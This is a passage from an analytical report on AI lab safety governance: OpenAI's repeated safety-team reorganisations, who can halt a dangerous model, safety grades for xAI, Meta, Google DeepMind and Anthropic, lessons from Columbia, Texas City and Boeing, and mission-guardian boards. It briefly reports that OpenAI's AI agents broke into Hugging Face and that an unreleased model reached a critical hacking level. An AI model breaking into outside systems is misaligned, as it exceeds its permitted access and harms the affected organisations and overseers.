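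Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and thought he had already told the company's leaders much of what he had to say. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he thought OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He also said he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in safety culture. The newsletter suggested that he may have softened his criticism to avoid scaring other careful people away from working there. That is possible, but he could have written the same farewell if he had been content at OpenAI.

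Altman had announced Mission Alignment, a team to promote OpenAI's stated mission, on 25 September 2024, with the safety researcher Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist. He left that July. Mission Alignment was closer to AGI Readiness, whose projects it was due to inherit, than to Superalignment, a technical research team more than three times as large. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and some other news reports nevertheless call it Superalignment's successor.

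Any such project needed a new team twice in about 16 months. OpenAI's case for moving safety staff depends on their duties moving with them, but a duty could be dropped at each move. Outsiders can follow the staff fairly well through news reports and job titles, but mostly cannot tell what happened to the projects.

### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its remaining safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving after the company moved to integrate its safety and research teams. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, already head of alignment, in her new post as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

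Mark Chen, the chief research officer, justified the change in a memo that Zeff obtained for *Wired*, saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them in much shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a separate statement, he said that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A critic could take the memo as evidence of production pressure, since it describes a company speeding up and then rearranging its safety staff to fit. Both accounts could be accurate. Gizmodo, which mocked the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership, found no direct evidence that the company had rearranged its safety teams to release products faster.

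Several other safety leaders left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, among the August departures. But the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left as OpenAI prepared to go public. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a count of twelve executives who had left that year. Because the turnover extended well beyond safety leaders, their exits are weaker evidence about safety than they would seem if listed alone.

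### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The team never had stable leadership. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that several teams were now sharing the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness.

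In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI called the change streamlining. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety.

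Engadget and TNW had both repeated the story. Engadget apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood the only change to be that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added OpenAI's denial above its original article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW published that update on 18 August.

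In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, and the work continues. Scandinaro's move is also undisputed. TNW says that he stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the people who do this work still form a team.

OpenAI's 2025 statement suggests that each side may be partly right. If the work was already spread across several teams, the *Financial Times* could be right that no single group does it all, and OpenAI could be right that little changed in July. Staff lists from June and August would help settle this, as would knowing whether the leads share a budget and whether anyone replaced Scandinaro. TNW wrote that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain presumably does, but she also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

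### From a dangerous test result to a halt

The practical question is who could stop a dangerous model. Suppose a test shows an unreleased model breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what should happen next, and news reports name some of the people involved.

| Step | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 | Unknown to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
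| Run the test | Several teams, with Scandinaro as head of preparedness and Heidecke as head of safety systems | Separate leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, all under Jain | How many staff each lead has |
| Report on the model's abilities and its safeguards | Probably the evaluation and safeguards teams | Probably the same staff | Who signs the reports |
| Assess the remaining risk and recommend a decision | Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired in 2025 | Safety Advisory Group, without Agarwal | Who chairs the group and who sits on it |
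| Accept or reject the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership | How often leaders have rejected one |
| Oversee the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The same committee | How often it has objected |

The known changes are in who holds the posts and whom they report to. Both before and after July, staff could recommend a halt but not order one. Even insiders have found the system hard to follow. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

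The merger could still matter early in the process, when a result is ambiguous. For example, the cybersecurity lead might want another week to find out whether a model crosses the threshold. The request may now go up through Jain to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. She can change how the model is trained, which is the advantage Chen had in mind, but she also has more reason than a separate head of safety would to worry about a week's delay. If she refuses, then even if nobody breaks a rule, the Safety Advisory Group may receive a report that makes the result look more certain than it is.

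OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's framework under California's Senate Bill 53, overlaps with the older framework, so part of the procedure now has a legal basis. A regulator could therefore ask for some of the names missing from the table. But assigning the same task to different people may not count as a change to the framework.

On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. It had come to this conclusion the night before. The Critical level calls for safeguards even during development. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026)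 that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

The new arrangement did produce a pause when the framework called for one, which counts against the idea that July's changes had disabled the process. But this was a fairly easy case, because the result was dramatic and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. Staff who had worked under the old arrangement had probably also designed many of the tests. As TNW pointed out, OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether safety staff forced the pause or executives would have ordered it anyway. A borderline result shortly before a launch that OpenAI badly wanted would be better evidence of how well the arrangement works.

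### Decline or integration

A few days after Superalignment closed, the law professor Peter Salib argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the company's commitment to safety had declined. OpenAI had itself said that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Salib wrote that for anyone who believed this, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem, because it had the leading models and plenty of money. He reasoned that people like Leike would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were clinging to their jobs, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have found equally prestigious work making AI more capable. He allowed that OpenAI might have honestly changed its mind about the danger, but thought it irresponsible to do so and disband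 the team within ten months.

The argument is good, but it assumes that OpenAI is the best place for safety work. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment research, left for Anthropic that August. A researcher who moves to a rival may think the rival does safety better. That reflects poorly on OpenAI, but it is far from showing that the company had given up on safety. Salib also treated the end of the team as the end of its work, but Kokotajlo's account suggests that some of that work continued elsewhere.

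The integration view has a different weakness. Chen said that safety staff needed to be closer to research, but isolation was not what held Superalignment back. Research managers already controlled the team's computing power and used that control to refuse its requests. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for the team's share of computing power. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If they are right, safety work at OpenAI depended heavily on a few well-placed people, and moving everyone else into research would not replace them unless the research managers argued for safety work themselves.

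The order of events does not show which reading is right. Some of the best evidence of weak safety work comes from before the closures. OpenAI gave staff just nine days to test GPT-4o before launch, according to Fortune (2024), and launched it days before disbanding Superalignment. There is also evidence of decline after the closures. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, which the company said was an unfair description. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. But Google had not yet published a safety report for its newest Gemini model either, so a cause common to both companies, such as competition, could explain the haste.

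The Astra pause shows even more clearly why the order of events doesn't prove cause. It came about a week after OpenAI supposedly broke up Preparedness, so judging by timing alone would imply that breaking up the team made the company more careful. Most effects of a reorganisation probably take months to appear, by which time much else has changed. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700 in the year to October 2024, and a company growing that fast will rearrange all kinds of teams.

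The evidence best fits the view that the closures were mainly a symptom of the safety teams' existing lack of influence. Superalignment had lost the dispute over computing power before OpenAI closed it, and none of the three closed teams appears to have had the power to stop a launch. This roughly matches the view that safety teams need independent authority to affect decisions, since closing a team that can only advise should not change launches much. The closures probably did more damage to long-term research, which needs the same people to work on a problem for years and has no launch date to force anyone to finish it. It is hard to say how much more, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the teams.

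## Whether instability goes with worse safety: other AI labs and older hazardous industries

OpenAI's record shows what happened to particular teams, but one company's record isn't enough to tell whether unstable labs are usually less safe. The other four labs went through very different amounts of upheaval in 2025 and 2026, and the Future of Life Institute graded all of them before and after much of it. Older hazardous industries have a longer record that includes accidents whose causes can be studied, and some countries regulate how companies in those industries may reorganise.

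### Reorganisations at the other four labs

Meta restructured its AI work repeatedly in 2025. In June Mark Zuckerberg put it under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). In August Wang split the division into four groups, for large language models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. This was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to a count by The Information cited in Capital Brief. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence* reported no layoffs in that round, though Fortune (2025) reported that at least one team was closing and that some executives would probably leave. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division.

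Meta has both cut and hired safety staff. In October 2025, it cut some of the people who reviewed new products for privacy and other risks, and automated part of their work. The following June, it hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI agents, and some of their staff, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta also has a director of alignment and risk, who is due to receive employees' reports of catastrophic dangers under a procedure the company was still writing in mid-2026. Its structure is unusually flat. A January 2026 organisation chart in Mann and Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs* lists more than 60 leaders and researchers, nearly 30 of whom report directly to Wang. Those researchers can take concerns straight to him, but a manager with that many direct reports has little time for each of them.

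xAI lost everyone who founded it except Elon Musk. Half of the original 12 had gone by February 2026, as Nolan reported in *X-odus* (2026), including Jimmy Ba, who led both research and safety. SpaceX's purchase that month valued the company at $250 billion. By late March the last two of Musk's 11 co-founders had reportedly left too, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Musk was by then rebuilding xAI from the ground up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). The company had also lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering within a year. More recently it laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

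xAI never had many safety staff to lose. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of them had recently left, including the head of product safety. A former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company, in remarks that Futurism's *Safety Last* repeated. In June a former engineer sued, alleging that xAI had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). All of this comes from people who had fallen out with the company, but the Future of Life Institute, working mostly from public documents, also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

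Google has mostly reorganised by adding teams to DeepMind. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The following year it moved its responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models, much the same reason OpenAI later gave for its own merger. The Gemini app team also moved in, followed in early 2025 by the teams that make Google's AI tools for developers. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, still runs it. Its long-term safety researchers kept their own team through the 2025 changes and published a 145-page plan for making very capable AI safe.

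Anthropic's leadership changed least. All seven of its founders were still there in early 2026, although one, Sam McCandlish, had handed the job of chief technology officer to an outsider in October 2025 and become chief architect. There was more turnover among its safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. Dylan Scandinaro left for OpenAI the same month.

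### The grades before and after

The first set of grades comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and the second from its July 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June. The overall score averages six subjects on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table below shows three of them.

| Lab | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
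| xAI | 1.17 (D) to 0.65 (F) | D to D- | D to F | C to D |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) to 1.32 (D+) | D to D+ | D to D+ | D- to D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) to 2.01 (C) | C+ to C+ | C- to C- | C to B- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) to 2.66 (C+) | B to C+ | B- to B | A- to B+ |

xAI fits the idea that instability harms safety. Meta doesn't, since it improved after a year of restructuring. The panel even noticed a change of attitude towards the risks of advanced AI at Meta after its leadership reshuffle, so new leaders may have brought some of the improvement with them. They published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests, both inside the company and with outsiders.

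Four cases can't settle much. When the labs are ranked by upheaval, roughly in the order of the table, and by how far their scores fell, only xAI has the same place in both rankings. If upheaval had nothing to do with safety, a match at least this close would still occur in 9 of the 24 possible orderings, and even a perfect match would occur in one. The ranking by upheaval is also a matter of judgement.

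OpenAI, a fifth case, had closed three safety teams by the time of the second edition but still came second overall. Its score fell by only about 0.03, but that crossed a grade boundary, so the Institute's table lists it as having slipped from C+ to C.

The stable labs score much higher than xAI and Meta, but the gap existed before most of xAI's founders left. In the July 2025 edition, xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06, while Anthropic scored 2.64. Meta's score then rose slightly, to 1.10, over the six months that included most of its restructuring. The harm from a reorganisation may take longer than six months to appear, or Meta may have had little safety work to disrupt.

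The comparison is also partly circular. The panel counts safety-linked departures as evidence when it grades governance, so a lab that publicly loses safety staff can lose marks for that alone. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, gained slightly in their safety framework grades because they had dedicated safety teams. A study that uses teams and departures to measure both instability and safety will find some relationship between the two, regardless of what happens to the models.

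Among the individual subjects, xAI's grades fell furthest in governance and information sharing, by a full letter each. Those grades depend heavily on what a company discloses, and 2026 was the first year xAI failed to return the Institute's questionnaire. Risk assessment is a better measure because it covers tests that were actually run. In that subject, xAI slipped from D to D-, while Anthropic, the most settled of the four, fell from B to C+. OpenAI fell by the same amount as Anthropic, so the panel may have become stricter with the leaders. On this measure, most of the apparent link between upheaval and declining safety disappears.

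The causation at xAI may also run the other way. Musk said he was restructuring for speed, but The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays a former employee's account that many colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's lack of safety standards. Another former employee said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. If they are right, weak safety helped drive people out. Both the weak safety and the departures then came from the preferences of Musk, the only founder who stayed, so a more stable xAI under his ownership might have been no safer.

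The next edition of the Index may be more informative. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a new Grok model in September, too late for the July grades. If xAI recovers with none of its original co-founders, their departures will look less important.

### What investigators found after Columbia, Texas City and the 737 MAX

Accident investigators can demand records and question staff, so they can learn much more than an outside panel reading documents. In three well-known inquiries, they found that reorganisation mattered, though in quite different ways.

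The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch and made a hole in the heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, and its report that August blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam. Foam had come loose on more than 80% of the flights for which there were pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers tried three times to get images of the damaged wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests.

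The board traced part of the trouble to a reorganisation. After Challenger, NASA had moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters in Washington so that the centres running it could not keep problems to themselves. In 1996 it moved control back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Bryan O'Connor, a former astronaut who directed the programme, objected that the move was a safety issue and that the Washington arrangement had worked for ten years without an accident. He lost the argument and resigned. NASA was also handing much of the daily work to a single contractor, while the shuttle's budget fell by roughly 40% in real terms over a decade.

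According to the board, the 1996 move removed a check that NASA had added because of an earlier disaster. The safety staff who remained also depended for their funding on the programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended a technical authority with its own money and no responsibility for the schedule. The move does not fully explain the loss of Columbia, because the shuttle flew for seven years under the new arrangement and foam had been falling off since the first flights.

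An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to study all five of its American refineries. The panel interviewed staff from the shop floor to the boardroom, surveyed the refinery workforces and sent in technical experts. Its report of January 2007 made ten recommendations. The main finding was that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its plants were safe. The number of slips and falls is a poor guide to the risk that a tower full of petrol components will overflow.

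The US Chemical Safety Board, not the Baker panel, investigated the causes of the explosion. It found that Texas City had failed to assess how changes to its people, policies and organisation might affect safety. After BP merged with Amoco, for instance, the refinery cut one of two operators at a control board. On the day of the explosion, the remaining operator was responsible for three process units, including the one that was overfilling. No one had worked out whether one person could manage all three during a start-up, when the work is heaviest.

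Boeing is the most recent and most mixed of the three cases. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture by outside experts. Over about a year, they read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people at six sites. Their February 2024 report contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that senior managers and other staff had very different ideas of Boeing's safety culture. It also found that safety procedures changed so often that employees were confused about them, particularly across different sites.

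Although Boeing's constant changes to procedures made safety harder to manage, the same panel approved of one reorganisation. Boeing had changed who managed the employees who check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. This made safety somewhat easier to manage, because other managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them. Some opportunities remained, since managers could still influence the employees' pay and decide who would lose their jobs first.

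Like the disasters that Barkett and colleagues chose, these cases show how a reorganisation can weaken a safeguard but not how often it does. Investigators do not conduct 200 formal interviews about a merger when no accident follows, and almost any large company will have reorganised in the decade before an accident.

### Studies that measure the effect

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by following many organisations, whether or not they had accidents. The results are less gloomy than the disaster reports and depend a good deal on the type of change.

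Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no deterioration in safety at American nuclear reactors that utilities sold to independent companies, and several safety measures improved. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Utilities had sold about half of the country's commercial reactors when several states deregulated their electricity markets, and some officials feared that owners working for profit would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold plants with changes at the unsold ones, which removes the effect of trends common to both.

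Hospital mergers had slightly worse results. In a 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues compared 246 American hospitals that had new owners with 1,986 that did not. Patients' ratings of their care fell modestly at the acquired hospitals, but death and readmission rates within 30 days did not change significantly. That is fairly reassuring about the danger to patients, although 30-day figures would miss a slow decline.

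Job cuts look more harmful. Michael Quinlan and Philip Bohle reviewed 86 studies of downsizing and job insecurity in 2009, and about 85% found worse health or safety among workers. But most of the studies measured injuries, stress and illness, and the Baker panel's main lesson was that injury rates are a bad guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Companies in trouble are also more likely to cut jobs, and may have been neglecting maintenance before the cuts.

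It would be unwise to combine these findings into one verdict on "instability". The reactors Hausman studied changed owners but kept their federal licences, resident inspectors and detailed operating rules. The closest parallel among the labs is SpaceX's purchase of xAI, where nothing comparable protected the safety work. Job cuts and the loss of experienced people seem more worrying than changes of owner or structure. If so, xAI's departures are a greater concern than its new owner, and Meta's October layoffs are a greater concern than its reorganisation.

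### How regulators control a reorganisation

Nuclear and chemical regulators already treat reorganisation as a safety risk, even though the statistical evidence is limited. In Britain, a nuclear operator must treat a reorganisation roughly as it would a change to the reactor.

Condition 36 of the standard British nuclear site licence requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The operator must classify each change by its importance to safety and write a justification before going ahead. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which issues the licences, can ask to see the justification for a major change. It can also order the operator to halt a reorganisation, and the operator may not resume without its consent.

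To show that a change is safe, an operator first needs to know what it is changing. British operators keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills that the site needs to remain safe. A manager who wants to merge two departments can compare the new structure with the baseline and see which posts would be empty or which person would be doing two jobs.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, gave chemical companies similar advice in *Organisational Change and Major Accident Hazards* (2003). Its method has three stages:

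1. The company plans the change, puts a senior person in charge of it and consults the staff who do the work.
2. It assesses the risks before anything moves. This means listing the safety tasks that people do now, matching each to someone in the new structure, and checking that the new person has the time and training. The company should test the new structure against difficult situations, such as an emergency at night, as well as normal days.
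3. It keeps watch during the transition and reviews the result afterwards, with measures chosen in advance.

The second stage is the most important part of the method, and it is hard because people do useful things that are not in their job descriptions. In 1992, Esso moved its engineers from a gas plant at Longford, Australia, to offices in Melbourne. The operators could still telephone them, but the engineers no longer walked past the control room and noticed odd readings. Nobody had been assigned to do this because nobody had thought of it as a task. An explosion at the plant in 1998 killed two people and cut off most of Melbourne's gas for about two weeks. The official inquiry criticised Esso for never assessing the risks of the move.

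The third stage is also easy to neglect. The US Federal Aviation Administration's safety office surveyed its own culture in both 2022 and 2023, but it had no proper baseline for judging whether the culture had improved because it changed the questionnaire between surveys. The change was sensible, since the first questionnaire was a general one that, as the National Academies pointed out, did not measure safety culture directly. A lab that wants to know whether a reorganisation has harmed its safety work should ask the same questions before and after.

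American rules are weaker on this point. The federal standard for hazardous chemical plants requires companies to assess changes to equipment and procedures, but does not clearly require them to assess mergers or staff cuts. After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the standard cover these too.

### Applying the method to an AI lab

None of the five labs is known to have published an assessment of this kind. OpenAI gave reasons for its July 2026 merger, and Meta circulated a memo about its four groups, but justifying a change is different from listing the safety tasks it affects. A lab may well have done such an assessment privately. If so, publishing even a short version would answer many questions that outsiders now try to answer from job titles.

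The law does not require a fresh assessment each time a company reorganises, either. California's law covers changes to a framework's text but probably not to the staff who carry it out. The European Union's code of practice comes closer, since companies that sign up must define who is responsible for managing serious risks and give those people adequate resources, but it does not require a fresh assessment after a reorganisation.

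An assessment of Jimmy Ba's departure from xAI, for example, would start with a list of every safety decision that went through him, formally or informally. The list might include reviewing the results of dangerous-capability tests, or restricting an image tool at the weekend if users were abusing it. For each decision, xAI would name a successor and confirm that the person had the authority and time to make it. The company might then run a drill with an imaginary incident to check that the right people were contacted. At a company of xAI's size, this would probably take a handful of people a few days.

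The comparison with reactors and refineries is imperfect. Regulators can stop a nuclear operator's reorganisation because the operator needs a licence, and no AI lab needs one. Regulators also can't control resignations. A lab can assess a merger before announcing it, but it can't require a founder to stay while it assesses the effects of their departure. At most, it can keep a list of posts that it could not safely leave empty and train deputies for them.

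The work also changes faster at AI labs. A refinery's safety tasks stay mostly the same over six months, so a baseline remains useful for years. At an AI lab, a new model may need tests that nobody had designed six months earlier. Barkett and colleagues make the related point that NASA drifted within mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, whereas frontier labs are "adolescent institutions" with no such foundation. A lab could still keep a shorter baseline covering who decides and who can object, since those roles should outlast any particular test.

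Condition 36 also puts the burden of proof on change, which makes sense if the existing organisation is safe. That may not be true of AI labs. Where safety staff have little influence, the rule would protect a bad arrangement. Meta's reshuffle seems to have improved its safety work, and Boeing's panel welcomed the new reporting lines for its inspectors. A sensible rule for labs would need to allow changes that strengthen safety staff quickly and those that weaken them slowly, and somebody would have to tell the two apart. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, Japan's regulator lacked staff, technical competence and independence from industry, according to a review that the National Academies cite. A regulator with the same weaknesses would struggle to judge whether merging a safety team into a research group was an improvement.

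## Whether boards and trusts can protect a mission from investors and staff

No regulator can veto an AI lab's reorganisation, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body with power over the company to protect its mission from investors. These bodies mostly work indirectly. They choose directors, the directors choose a chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to train and when to launch. This works only if people lower down accept the decisions made above them, which they did not do at OpenAI in November 2023.

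### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, because the directors chose their own successors. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive or one another.

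By that autumn the board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

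Investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Talks broke down on Sunday night, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research group to lead, with jobs for any colleagues who wanted to follow. In an open letter on Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed it, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman.

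The staff had mixed motives. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to take its side. They could also sell shares in a pending deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth little if most employees had left.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Sutskever left the company the following May, and Mira Murati, who had served as interim chief executive for two days, left that September. Both founded AI companies, and neither gave the new company a separate body to protect its mission. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed his dismissal for the new board. The firm concluded that he was dismissed because of a breakdown of trust, not worries about product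 safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required dismissal.

The directors had the same legal power on Tuesday as on Friday, but using it would have left them in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued it for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose. A federal jury found against him on 18 May 2026. The case was about promises made when OpenAI was founded, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. But the lawsuit required several people involved in the dismissal to testify under oath.

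Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that the outside directors had asked him to set out his concerns and that he had sent them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was no longer friendly with Altman. He also called the board inexperienced and its process rushed. He said the directors discussed merging OpenAI into Anthropic over the weekend of the crisis, and that Toner argued that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

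Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports. Toner had already said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures.

These are the recollections of people who lost the dispute, and Altman's supporters remember it differently. Still, the testimony shows that the outside directors were part-time, had no investigators of their own, and relied on executives to tell them what the chief executive was doing. This made it hard for them to judge whether they should use their power to dismiss him. When staff demanded reasons, the directors had a memo based largely on evidence from one colleague, who soon signed the letter against them.

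### The argument that guardians do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because a company that keeps needing money will eventually overcome any resistance to its investors. In the Harvard working paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. A guardian whom investors cannot remove does not risk losing her seat for wrecking the company, as a director who answers to shareholders does. A goal like benefiting humanity is also too open-ended for anyone to write a contract that rewards her for pursuing it well. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals". Their worst case is "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

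Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that the consumer-goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let it keep a separate board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever ran operations and finance. Any disputes stayed private for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Customers boycotted both companies, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the territories Israel controls.

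Fried told Gioino that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety" at OpenAI in November 2023, and Reiter reads the events in the same way. In their account, the directors put investors' whole stake at risk by firing Altman because they thought he could not be trusted with a mission centred on safety. Altman came back, most of the directors left, and several of the researchers most concerned with safety later quit to start competitors.

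In their paper, Fried and Reiter view Anthropic more favourably because a large enough majority of its investors can remove the guardian, a provision they call a "kill switch" and Anthropic calls a failsafe. They expect guardians who can lose their jobs to steer the company but back down before investors revolt, though they admit that such guardians are also more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would help society much, since rivals without guardians would take up the profitable work those labs refused. This is close to the view that competition decides how labs behave.

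### Three cases and another explanation

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind. Other companies controlled by a charitable body either have no outside investors, like the clothing company Patagonia, or have a mission that fits well with making money, like the chocolate maker Hershey. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public crisis. Crises in both cases are worrying but prove little, particularly as one arrangement ran for twenty years before it failed. The paper discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes it covers.

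A critic could also fairly say that the directors in both crises had too little power rather than too much, because they lost to people who controlled something the company could not do without. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors could object to a licence, but Unilever used its control of the operations and the money to get round them. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, treats Ben & Jerry's as an example of a social mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. At OpenAI, the directors had full legal control, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could employ them.

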